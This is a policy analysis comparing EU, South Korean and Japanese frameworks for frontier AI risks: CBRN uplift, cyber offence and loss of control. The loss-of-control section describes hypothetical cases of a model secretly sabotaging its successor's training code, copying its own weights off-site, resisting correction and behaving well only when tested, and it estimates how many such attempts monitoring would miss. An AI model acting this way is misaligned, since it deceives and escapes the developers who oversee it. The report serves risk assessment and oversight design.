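Japan's first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025) lists criminal use of AI among the social risks and cyberattacks among the national security risks. The English translation does not mention CBRN or terrorism, but whether the Japanese original does is unconfirmed. Under the closest measure, the police and the communications ministry are to respond to crimes such as cyberattacks and fraud.

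The second plan extends this measure to "various forms of terrorism including CBRNE terrorism", where the E stands for explosives. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) had already used this wording in the draft of 19 June. Between the draft and the July plan, the government replaced "high-performance AI" with "highly capable frontier AI" in several neighbouring measures but left this one unchanged.

| | First plan, December 2025 | Draft, 19 June 2026 | Second plan, July 2026 |
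|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes named | Cyberattacks and fraud | Cyberattacks and fraud | Cyberattacks and fraud |
| Terrorism | Not in the English text | Including CBRNE terrorism | Including CBRNE terrorism |
| Lead body | National Police Agency | National Police Agency | National Police Agency |
| Other bodies | Communications ministry | Cabinet Secretariat and communications ministry | Cabinet Secretariat and communications ministry |

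The English sentence mentions cyberattacks "that maliciously use AI" and then adds fraud, other crimes and terrorism, so it does not make clear whether the terrorism must involve AI. In a plan about AI, the natural reading is that it must. The only method the sentence mentions is improving the ability to deal with AI-related cyber incidents, which would do little against someone who has learned from a chatbot how to release a toxin.

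Because the measure assigns the work to the state and sets no test for developers, it only mentions the risk as a concern.

Another part of the plan could matter more for developers. Japan's Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to evaluate highly capable frontier AI to deter events that threaten national security. A biological attack would be such an event, so J-AISI could use this mandate to study CBRN uplift. But the plan's example of a national security risk is an autonomous cyberattack, and the performance it specifies for evaluation is cybersecurity, so J-AISI would have to decide for itself to include CBRN weapons.

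The plan also promotes AI for drug discovery and for scientific research in general. Some of the knowledge involved could also help an attacker, but the plan's measures on drug discovery and on CBRNE terrorism don't refer to each other. The health ministry is in charge of the drug discovery measures, and the police lead on terrorism.

### South Korea's unconfirmed wording

The natural Korean search term is 화생방, which abbreviates the words for chemical, biological and radiological. It omits nuclear, so a thorough search would also include 핵 (nuclear), 생물무기 (biological weapons), 화학무기 (chemical weapons) and the English abbreviation CBRN.

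Some of these terms may appear in the full safety notice, the final safety guideline or the publications of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, but this is unconfirmed. Neither the August 2026 draft notice's definition of risk nor the decree's condition on broad and serious effects names a type of weapon.

A mention of CBRN in the safety guideline would matter more than one in the institute's Korean guide to the EU Code, because the ministry addresses the guideline to the companies that have the safety duty. A mention in the guide would not make CBRN a Korean category.

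Under the confirmed wording, a general clause covers CBRN uplift because these weapons threaten life. But the clause doesn't require companies to compare people who have the model with people who don't, so two companies could assess the same model in incompatible ways, for example by counting dangerous answers or by running an experiment.

### A trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial comparing novices with and without access to language models from mid-2025. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with access completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

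If the groups were about the same size, these percentages mean roughly four people against five. The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices finish the sequence, but it can't exclude a modest effect in either direction. Assuming equal groups, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −9 to +6 percentage points. An uplift of six points would nearly double the success rate of the group without models. The result is evidence against a very large effect on novices, but only weak evidence about a smaller one.

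For a signatory of the EU Code, the trial is directly relevant to barriers to entry. It provides little evidence about potential impact, because testing novices can't show how much a model would help a trained team. Samwald and colleagues also expect evaluations to have adequate sample sizes and statistical power, and to document how the test differs from the real world, where an attacker might have more time than a volunteer, or less supervision and worse equipment.

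A signatory could cite the trial as background information on the risk, but would still have to evaluate its own model, because models have improved greatly since mid-2025. The Code does allow some comparison with older models. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as a "safe reference model" if the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The new model must then score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, raise no materially different risk scenario, and have no known differences that could materially increase the risk. A developer could hardly use a model from early 2025 to clear one that is much better at biology.

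J-AISI's item on harmful output could produce the opposite verdict on the same models. A model has to answer the participants' laboratory questions to be of any use to them. If an evaluator classed those answers as information usable for biological weapons, the model would fail because of a weakness in its safeguards, even though the participants who received the answers did no better than the others.

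Under the Korean draft, a company could use the trial to argue that the possibility of harm to life is small. An official could reply that the draft also counts the severity of the potential harm, which is extreme for a biological weapon. The draft gives no rule for weighing a low probability against a catastrophic outcome, so both could claim to have applied the definition correctly.

### Known weapons and novel ones

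In September 2026, Anthropic distinguished between help with non-novel weapons, which people already know how to make, and help with novel weapons that don't exist yet, such as a toxin that current treatments can't counter.

The distinction between known and novel weapons resembles the Code's two tests but doesn't match them exactly. The main worry about known weapons is often lower barriers, meaning that more people could make them, while for novel weapons it is often greater impact, meaning that skilled people could do more damage. But a model could also increase the impact of a known poison by helping experts spread it more widely, and a company that looked for greater impact only in novel weapons would overlook this.

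The Code allows such company thresholds. Signatories define and must justify their own systemic risk tiers, the levels of risk they use to decide whether a model is acceptable. Separate tiers for known and novel weapons would be reasonable, but a signatory would have to address any of the four kinds of weapon that the tiers left out. The trial by Hong and colleagues could inform a tier for novices and known weapons, but citing it as evidence about novel weapons would be a serious mistake.

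J-AISI's item works much better for known weapons than for new ones. The guide describes an automated method in which the evaluator defines harmful strings in advance and checks that the system doesn't produce them. The list can't include the name or recipe of an undiscovered toxin. The item's wording still covers information about such a toxin, since it "could be used" for a chemical or biological weapon, but an expert would have to recognise the danger in an answer no one has seen before.

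The Korean draft doesn't distinguish between known and novel weapons either, though both can threaten life. Under the September 2025 draft, a developer could have argued that a weapon nobody has invented is not "technically foreseeable". In Japan, the second plan's measure on CBRNE terrorism covers both kinds of weapon, but police who have prepared for known poisons may have no detector or antidote for a new one. An early warning would most likely have to come from the developer, but the measure doesn't call for one.

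## Cyber offence

The EU Code applies the same two tests to cyber offence as to CBRN weapons: whether a model lowers the barriers to entry, and whether it increases the potential impact. Unlike the CBRN entry, the cyber entry limits the risk to "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems (Samwald et al., Appendix 1.4).

### How large and how sophisticated

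Read literally, the opening words cover only attacks that are both large-scale and sophisticated. They would exclude a fraudster who has a model send the same clumsy email to a million people, because that attack isn't sophisticated. They would also exclude a spy who uses a model for three months to get into one architect's laptop, because that attack is small. An attack that exploits an unknown flaw in popular accounting software and empties the accounts of 10,000 firms clearly meets both conditions.

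The Code doesn't specify whether to measure scale by the number of systems attacked or the number of people affected, which matters for an attack on a single power station. Counting the people affected makes more sense, because the definition expressly includes critical systems, and an attack on one of them can harm a whole region.

The next sentence of the definition doesn't repeat either condition. It covers lower barriers and greater impact in "offensive cyber operations". Its four examples are finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), writing exploits (programs that use them), helping to carry out an operation, and extending an attack to more targets. The sentence begins with "This includes", and under the Code's glossary such a list is part of the required minimum. That makes it hard to argue that help for beginners doesn't count until their attacks become large. The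 signatory must examine whether its model lowers barriers, even if it then concludes that beginners would manage only small attacks.

The cyber offence entry is narrower than the CBRN entry because it covers attacks but not accidents. If an agent wipes a hospital's appointment records while tidying a database, the failure is serious but isn't cyber offence. The word "enabling" is also a better fit for a model that helps a criminal than for agents that attack on their own initiative, as may have happened at Hugging Face. A signatory can't use this gap to avoid assessing such agents, however, because it must also assess loss of control.

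### Three things called cybersecurity

Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body, divides its AI security news digest, *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 3 月号* (2026), into the security of AI itself, the use of AI for security, and the response to cyberattacks that misuse AI. Official texts often use "cybersecurity" for all three, so a long passage about cybersecurity may contain nothing about cyber offence.

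A hospital could encounter attacks with a model, attacks on a model, and defence with a model. A criminal might use a model to break into its network. Someone else might plant false images in its diagnostic model's training data so that the model misses tumours. The hospital might then install another model to watch the network for intruders.

J-AISI's *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響* (2026) covers AI-specific attacks on models, such as planting false training data or copying a model by exploiting its answers. It excludes the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device, because it assumes that defences against ordinary break-ins are in place. The report of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' subcommittee on AI security starts from attacks on AI itself that could cause improper outputs or stop systems that contain AI.

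The EU Code concentrates on ordinary theft. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against a defined set of attackers, including outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Appendix 4 lists measures such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every device that stores them.

Someone who steals a model could remove its safeguards and use it for cyber offence. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, Commitment 6's duty to protect against theft no longer applies to that model, since there is nothing left to steal. The duty to assess cyber offence still applies, and becomes more important because the developer can no longer choose who uses the model.

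The table sorts the main passages under the three headings.

| Text | Attacks with a model | Attacks on a model | Models for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Specified systemic risk | Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 | Balance between offence and defence, as a factor in the assessment |
| Korean draft notice of August 2026 | General clause in the definition of risk | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
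| First Japanese AI Basic Plan | Cyberattacks as a national security risk and a crime | Evaluation of security measures for models | Use of AI for security in various fields |
| Second Japanese AI Basic Plan | Autonomous attacks, and evaluation of models' cyber performance | Sharing of information on AI vulnerabilities | Finding and fixing flaws with frontier AI |

### From one word to an attack sequence in Japan

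In the first AI Basic Plan, Japan's Cabinet Office gave cyberattacks as its only example of a national security risk from AI. It also recognised "AI-enabled attacks" as a new challenge and promised frameworks to counter them. A developer could not tell from this whether the concern was models that give attackers minor help, such as correcting their spelling, or models that carry out attacks themselves.

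The second plan is much more specific. In it, Japan's Cabinet Office describes concern that agentic AI could find weaknesses in a system by itself, work out how to attack it, carry out the attack and revise its approach along the way. The ability to revise matters most because a conventional attack program usually stops when it meets an unexpected defence, whereas an agent can look for another way in. Elsewhere the plan describes threats as already materialising through autonomous attacks that discover unknown vulnerabilities.

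Between the two plans, on 7 April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats*, Anthropic says the model can find and exploit thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) with little human guidance once directed to do so. The Japanese government acted quickly on this claim. On 14 May, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called the search for vulnerabilities a "race against time", according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*. Four days later, her government adopted a package of defensive measures.

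The draft of the second plan followed on 19 June. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reported that the draft highlighted the growing risk of AI-driven cyberattacks with models such as Mythos "in mind". The provisional English translation of the final plan doesn't name Mythos, so the evidence for the link is Jiji's report and the May documents, which do name it. Mythos is a good explanation for the new cyber passages but not for the plan as a whole, most of which is about getting Japanese organisations to use AI.

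Several of the plan's measures concern models directly. J-AISI is to collect information on the "cybersecurity performance of AI models" and evaluate it. The plan also calls for more technical staff at the institute and a way to feed its results into ministries' rules and guidelines. The evaluation is the part of the plan closest to the EU's requirement to assess cyber offence, because it would measure what a model can do.

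But the plan gives this work to a public institute and doesn't oblige developers to hand over their models. J-AISI can test a model that anyone can buy, but it needs the company's consent to test one offered only to selected partners. The plan also doesn't define "performance", which could mean skill at breaking into systems or at repairing them.

The other Japanese texts that name this risk to developers, the December 2025 guidelines and the AI Guidelines for Business, are voluntary. The bill that a government panel outlined in November 2026 would instead require providers of advanced AI services to take measures to prevent cyberattacks. Its final wording will have to make clear whether that means attacks by the providers' customers, attacks on the providers themselves, or both. A provider could comply with a rule about attacks on itself by improving its own security, without testing its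 model.

### Project YATA-Shield

The package of 18 May is called Project YATA-Shield. According to the official summary in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror. The idea is to see the threat accurately, as in a mirror, and then defend against it.

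Japan's package of cyber defence measures covers operators in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. One group of measures is for finding and repairing flaws, and includes developing new tools, cooperating with foreign governments and large technology companies, and technical support from J-AISI. The other group helps the organisations that have to install the repairs, starting with finance, where the government wants to test measures before extending them to other fields.

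The government issued alerts to critical infrastructure operators, government bodies and software vendors. Nine government bodies signed the alert to infrastructure operators, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026). It cites Mythos as an example of the rapid progress that operators should prepare for. It warns that attackers with such models could strike faster and on a larger scale, and could exploit flaws extremely soon after they are discovered. The alert therefore advises operators to keep track of their equipment, control access, make backups and decide in advance which flaws to fix first.

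The alert is a request, but the ministries intend to check how far operators have complied. It also encourages operators to use capable AI to detect threats and find flaws. The only part about the security of AI itself is a footnote reminding operators to manage the risk that confidential information will leak or end up in a model's training data.

Model developers aren't among YATA-Shield's three audiences. A frontier developer that also sells software counts as a vendor and should remove flaws before release and supply patches quickly afterwards, but this applies only to weaknesses in its own products. YATA-Shield includes no request for developers to measure or limit a model's ability to break into other companies' products.

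YATA-Shield has since become part of regular cybersecurity policy. On 31 July, the government's cybersecurity headquarters adopted a set of documents that included common standards for critical infrastructure and the annual programme Cybersecurity 2026. In a note for the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 清水 and 石川 (2026) discuss YATA-Shield under that programme.

Japan also sought access to Mythos, the Anthropic model that had caused the alarm. After Anthropic widened access, the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, called it "a major step forward", according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence*. The government didn't disclose whether any company outside the financial sector could use the model.

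### South Korea's response to Mythos

South Korea reacted at about the same time. On 8 May, the Ministry of Science and ICT discussed foreign AI companies' new cybersecurity projects with experts and Korean model developers, including SK Telecom and Upstage, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Responds to 'Mythos Security Shock'* (2026). Five days later, the National Security Office met with ministries and decided to set up a joint team to share information on vulnerabilities and act on it immediately, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Security Office Holds Meeting to Review AI Hacking Threats*.

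After Mythos, the ministry announced a draft plan on 29 May for private-sector information security in response to AI-based cyber threats. Digital Today's *Government launches public-private response system for hacker-grade AI cyber threats* attributes the plan to concern that AI could find vulnerabilities faster than existing security could respond. On 3 June, the ministry confirmed that it would take part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos. Digital Today reported that the Korea Internet & Security Agency took on the practical work and was also testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber for its own tasks.

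These steps all concern defence. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has also issued guidance on how developers should test their own models' ability to attack. The full wording of the safety notice and the final safety guideline on this point is also unconfirmed. A search of the Korean texts should look for 사이버 공격 (cyberattack), 해킹 (hacking) and 취약점 (vulnerability). Finding only 보안 (security) would prove little, because that word fits equally well in a rule about protecting a model from theft.

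Without a named category for cyber offence, a developer would have to start from the August 2026 draft's general clause on life, bodily safety and fundamental rights. That clause covers many cyberattacks quite well. For example, locking a hospital's records endangers life, publishing them infringes the right to privacy, and emptying a bank account infringes the right to property.

It works less well when the victim is the state. Suppose a model helps a foreign intelligence service copy the plans of a naval base. Nobody has lost money or private data, and a ministry doesn't have fundamental rights in the way a citizen does. An official could argue that the theft may lead to deaths in a later war, but that argument relies on a long chain of reasoning. The pending bill on models that seriously endanger national security would fit this case better.

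### The British network test

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish the observed 30% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. Small gains in reliability can therefore greatly increase success in long attacks, so a result from April 2026 may soon understate what newer models can do. Later models' results on the same test are unconfirmed.

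An attacker may also be able to try again. With a 30% chance each time, ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a real company might notice the first failure and strengthen its defences. Results from a simulated network apply to real networks only as far as their defences are similar.

Under the EU Code, an attack with 32 successful steps is good evidence of sophistication. Scale is more doubtful, since all the attempts were on a single simulated target. The signatory would still have to consider scale, because a model that can attack one network unaided can attack many at once if someone pays for the computing power. Appendix 1.3 lists this ability to run in parallel among the possible sources of systemic risk. The signatory would also have to consider who could get access to the model and whether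 they could have carried out the attack without it. The test alone doesn't measure how much the model adds, which may be only speed for an expert team but the ability to carry out the attack at all for a beginner.

Under the Korean draft, the result matters only if it indicates possible harm to people. An official could argue that it does because hospitals and banks run similar networks, and the definition's reference to the whole life cycle would support looking beyond the test. A developer could reply that the success rate on a protected network might be close to zero. The draft has no rule for settling this disagreement. Nobody would have to report the test as an incident, because it harmed no one.

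The second Japanese plan describes this type of attack almost exactly, and J-AISI could run a similar test under its new mandate. The test item in J-AISI's guide is less suitable because it checks whether a system withholds information usable for cyberattacks. A model that explains the first step would fail it, as would one that completes all 32 steps.

Japan's alert of 18 May cites the British evaluation as confirming the value of regular updates, strict access control, careful configuration and thorough logs, which is useful advice for potential victims such as water companies. The Japanese government thus treated a test of a model's ability to attack mainly as a lesson for defenders, whereas a signatory of the EU Code would have to treat a comparable result as evidence about its own model.

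### A model that works for defenders

Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether you want to fix it or exploit it. Suppose a model discovers that anyone on a hospital's network can change the dose on its infusion pumps. The manufacturer writes a patch within a week, but hospitals take three months to install it. An attacker who learns of the flaw when the patch is released has most of those three months to exploit it. The discovery makes patients safer in the long run, but it may put them at greater risk until every hospital has installed the patch.

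The EU Code's definition of cyber offence includes "automated vulnerability discovery" as an example, so a signatory must assess a model with this ability even if its customers are defenders. The outcome may well be favourable. The Code lists the balance between offence and defence among the sources of risk, along with the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. If defenders get the model first and fix the worst flaws, attacks may become less likely, and the signatory can include that in its estimate.

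The Code gives limiting access as an example of a safety measure, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare slides describe how two companies used it. Anthropic restricted Mythos to large technology companies, critical infrastructure operators and similar organisations, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to some verified users. This is a sensible way to give defenders a head start, but it depends on the developer's checks and its customers' security. A dishonest employee at one approved company could use the model against another.

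The Korean draft's definition would probably cover the infusion-pump case, because the flaw endangers lives and the model's report could reach the wrong person. The company would reply that the flaw existed before the model found it, so the report only allowed someone to fix it. The report could add to the danger until the flaw is fixed and reduce it afterward, and the draft doesn't specify whether a company may weigh lives saved later against lives endangered now. The safety duty would apply only if the system met the decree's three conditions, and it is unconfirmed whether Mythos does.

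Japanese texts differ in whether they address the defensive or offensive use of frontier AI. The second plan recommends using it to find and fix vulnerabilities, including in the government's own systems. Under the December guidelines, developers should assess whether criminals could misuse the same model for attacks. The AI Guidelines for Business cover both uses by repeating the G7's remark that offensive capabilities can also serve defence. J-AISI's test item is poorly suited to defensive work, because a report on an unrepaired flaw is also information that someone could use for a cyberattack. A model could therefore pass the test by refusing to write reports that defenders, such as hospitals, need.

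## What a developer must do differently when a risk is named

Suppose a company has trained a model that can write and run software on its own for a whole working day. It wants to sell the model and use it in-house to write training code for the next one. What it must do about loss of control depends heavily on whether it works under the EU Code, the Korean rules or Japan's guidance.

### From identification to release under the EU Code

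The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. They identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, reduce them and start again. During development they also run lighter tests at trigger points they have chosen and justified, such as a certain amount of training compute.

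Because loss of control is a specified systemic risk, the company doesn't have to decide whether to include it. It goes straight to writing scenarios, which describe how the danger could come about. For example, the model might hide a flaw in the training code so that its successor resists correction, or it might copy its own weights to a rented server. The company chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed they are, as long as its choice is appropriate.

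The company then gathers general information, tests the model, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm, either in words such as "moderate" or as a range of numbers. The tests must be state of the art and partly open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody predicted. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and under the Code at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks. Independent outside testers must also examine the model, unless it is similar to one already accepted as safe or the company can't find anyone qualified despite an early search. If it finds nobody, it must treat the missing test as additional uncertainty.

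For the scenario about the hidden flaw, testers might set the model 1,000 programming tasks, each with an opportunity for sabotage. If the model sabotages none of them, its true sabotage rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the company runs 200,000 such tasks a year, that rate would mean about 600 attempts, and a monitoring program that catches 95% of them would miss 30. The true number could be higher if the model avoided sabotage only because it detected the test.

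The company must next set measurable systemic risk tiers, defined in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may add propensities to the definitions but can't rely on them alone. Requiring capabilities suits loss of control, because 1,000 well-behaved test runs are weak reassurance about a model that could sabotage its successor if it tried.

The company then compares the model with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. For example, if the monitoring program caught only 80% of the 600 attempts, it would miss 120. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it can't release the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. The rule also covers further development and use, so it applies even if the company keeps the model in-house.

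The developer normally sends the AI Office a report by the time of release, although the Office may allow a short delay. The report must justify the decision and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check some of the model's behaviour for themselves.

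After release, the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend mainly on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Loss of control has no deadline of its own, but if a model removes its own weights, that counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company must report within five days. A company probably wouldn't have to report a model that resists retraining in a laboratory and harms nobody, but it might have to revise its risk assessment.

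### What changes when a risk is on the EU list

Once a signatory identifies a systemic risk, it follows mostly the same procedure whether or not the risk is on the list. The table compares loss of control with discrimination, which a signatory must consider but may conclude isn't systemic.

| Step | Loss of control | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Automatic | Only if the signatory finds that it is systemic |
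| Scenarios, tests and estimates | Required | Required once identified |
| Criteria for accepting the risk | Capability tiers | Capability tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Forecast of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Required | Required only if the signatory uses tiers |
| Decision with a safety margin | Required | Required once identified |

Because a signatory must set tiers for the four specified risks, it must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made with other companies.

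Companies can discuss such work in the Signatory Taskforce, a forum under the Code. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models' real-world use and behaviour could support risk assessments and complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. For the programming model, records of real projects might reveal sabotage that 1,000 artificial tasks had missed. It is unconfirmed what the Taskforce has concluded about forecasting the four specified risks or assessing manipulation.

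### Thresholds for a hypothetical company

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what tiers for loss of control could look like. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer. It uses "we" throughout and repeats the Code's four categories almost word for word, so a reader could mistake it for a real company's policy. METR drew it primarily from the Code, and no company had adopted it when it was published, so it isn't evidence that the EU list has influenced developers or that they independently agree with it.

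The example divides loss of control into two tiers. A model reaches the AI research tier if it can complete, with 50% reliability, realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. Before using such a model in-house, the developer would have to limit its opportunities for sabotage and test whether it could get around those limits. A governance board and an outside organisation would also have to approve a reasoned case that the model won't sabotage the company or dangerously accelerate AI development.

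The other tier covers models that could sabotage safety-critical work, for instance by disabling monitoring or making a successor misaligned without anyone noticing. It closely fits the hidden-flaw scenario but is harder to measure. A tester can time an expert on a programming project, but to test for undetected sabotage, they must give the model something realistic to sabotage and have people try to catch it.

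METR acknowledges that some of the tiers have no clear way to be measured and that the safeguards may be insufficient. Its revision of 18 November 2025 adds requirements from California's frontier AI law and marks which passages come from that law and which from the Code. In that version, METR says it doesn't believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer that copied it wouldn't necessarily comply with the Code.

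### South Korea: the company draws up the list

If the same model met the three conditions in South Korea's decree, the company would have to list the risks itself to comply with Article 32. Its only guidance would be the August 2026 draft's general clause on life, bodily safety and fundamental rights.

The company might list wrong medical advice, leaks of personal data and unfair treatment of job applicants, all of which clearly fit. The hidden flaw in the training code is harder to place, because nobody outside the company would notice it for months and the harm would depend on what the successor did later. If the company leaves the flaw out, it does not have to assess or mitigate it under that heading. The official who reads the submission would have to notice the omission and argue that in-house programming can threaten people's lives or rights.

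If the company does include loss of control, it still largely decides how to test for it and how much risk to accept. It is unconfirmed whether the full draft notice or the final safety guideline prescribes a method.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute could supply a list of risks. Article 12 of the Act, quoted in the institute's slides on its work (Korea AISI, 2025), gives it the tasks of defining and analysing AI safety risks, studying how to evaluate them, and supporting companies' safety work under Article 32. Article 12 also describes AI safety as a state that protects people's lives, bodies and property and maintains trust in a society that uses AI. This description partly answers Kim and Hong's criticism that the Act leaves safety undefined, though it includes no measure of probability or severity.

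The slides also list risks from general-purpose AI. They place loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability and bias, and place cyber intrusion and information about CBRN weapons under malicious use. A company that used the slides as a checklist would find all three risks this report compares, but the slides don't oblige it to use them that way. Grouping loss of control with unreliability could also encourage engineers to look only for mistakes, even though a model that deliberately hides a flaw may make very few.

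### Japan: tests without a release decision

The J-AISI guide already has test items on agents escaping human control, so a company that follows it doesn't have to argue that this could happen. For the programming model, the company would check the agent's access rights, its monitoring, its stop function, and whether it drifts from its goal over a full day's work.

These checks could reveal a broken stop function or excessive access rights within days. They are less suited to finding the hidden flaw, because the agent needs to edit the training code to do its job, so limiting its access wouldn't prevent the sabotage. The company would have to notice that one permitted change among thousands was harmful, for example by having a second programmer or another model review the code.

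The biggest difference from the EU procedure comes after the tests. A Japanese company may repair the faults it finds, decide that the remaining risk is small and release the model. Since the guide is voluntary, the company may also release the model without repairing anything. It doesn't have to set a tier or send the results to J-AISI. A conscientious company could repair the faults, set a tier and send the results anyway, but a customer who hears that it "followed the guide" can't tell which parts it followed or what result it considered good enough.

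### The case for naming risks

The best argument for naming risks is that a company may prefer not to look for a danger if finding it could delay a release. Under a general clause, the company can avoid looking by interpreting the clause narrowly, but a mandatory list removes that option.

Naming a risk doesn't guarantee that a developer will examine it seriously. A signatory could well write a thin chapter on loss of control, call the risk low and cite the Code's principle of proportionality. But the chapter would still have to contain scenarios, a measurable risk tier and samples from the tests, and an official can challenge these more easily than an omission.

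Naming a risk also helps outsiders compare companies. The EU's AI Office can look under the same heading in every signatory's report. In South Korea, one company might report the hidden flaw under cybersecurity, another might report it under reliability, and a third might not report it.

Signatories can still apply different standards under the same heading. One could set its tier for AI research at projects of eight hours and another at 40 hours, as long as each could justify its choice. METR's example also leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its CBRN tier, on the grounds that radiological weapons would cause relatively few deaths and that no model could overcome the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. The Code names all four kinds of weapon, so the AI Office would have to decide whether those reasons are good enough. Officials can at least dispute the reasons, because they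 are in writing.

Naming a risk also makes it possible to set a threshold for it. No one can sensibly set a single number for "safety", but a company can measure whether a model completes an eight-hour research project. Such a threshold may measure the wrong thing, though. A model that fails the project could still be very good at deceiving the person who checks its work, so a company should be wary of relying on one capability threshold for loss of control.

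### Keeping a list up to date

Lists of named risks become outdated, and defenders of general clauses can argue that a broad word such as "safety" covers a new danger from the day it appears. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's text addressed this problem in an accompanying statement. They recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. They also called for a technical foresight unit, because nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following frontier developments and working out what they meant for the Office.

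Two years is a long time between reviews, but the Code's open search covers part of the gap. If models became able to harm people in an unexpected way before the next review, a signatory couldn't ignore it just because the list was old. Signatories must also review their own risk framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works.

General clauses can avoid becoming outdated, but each company then has to keep up with new dangers by itself. A small developer might not hear of a danger that a larger competitor recently discovered. Even an imperfect official list lets the small developer benefit from what others have learned.

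A fixed list can also create unnecessary work. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned that the EU's compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Companies with fairly ordinary models could then have to set risk tiers for nerve agents and self-replication. Models similar to accepted ones are exempt from outside testing, which reduces the burden. The chairs preferred to change the scope, for instance by raising the threshold, which is more sensible than removing risks from the list for the most capable models.

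### Do lists narrow the search?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) supports the worry that lists draw attention towards known dangers. The paper scores policies that twelve AI companies published after the Seoul summit, each on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

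Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks was 16%. As a critic of risk lists would expect, most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies focused on categories fixed in advance, such as CBRN and cyber offence.

The study can't show that lists cause the pattern. It has no comparison group of companies working under a general clause, and such companies might search even less. The scores measure written commitments, so they would miss a company that looks for unknown dangers without promising to. Low scores are therefore better evidence of what companies fail to promise than of how safe their models are. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes largely from earlier work by Campos, who also co-wrote the study.

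Some of the findings also suggest that naming a risk is not enough, because companies can recognise a danger without having a remedy for it or knowing when to stop. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies typically described open research directions instead. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

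The study also suggests that companies could do better with methods already in use. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 51% overall and 47% on identifying risks. The EU Code encourages such improvement by combining the list with an open search and open-ended tests. How well this works will depend on whether the AI Office checks the search as carefully as it checks the four mandatory chapters.

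### The place of rights harms

Critics also fear that a list of catastrophic risks takes time and staff away from examining harms to people's rights. If a signatory has twelve evaluators and assigns three to each of the four specified risks, none are left to check whether the model treats women and men differently when it ranks job applicants. The Code's open search for other risks gives non-discrimination and privacy as examples, but an overstretched team might review both only briefly.

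The incident rules provide some protection. If a signatory's model leads to an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, the signatory must report it within 15 days, even if it didn't identify the risk beforehand. It must also investigate the cause and use what it learns in later assessments. These steps come too late for the applicants, but the signatory would find it hard to ignore the same harm in its next assessment.

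General clauses can also lead companies to neglect some risks. A large company in South Korea probably already has privacy lawyers and tests for bias, and the Korean definition of risk clearly includes privacy and equality. The company could write a long and honest report on these and never examine whether its model can evade oversight. A company short of time will tend to assess the harms it already knows how to assess, so a list is most useful for risks that few companies have experience with.

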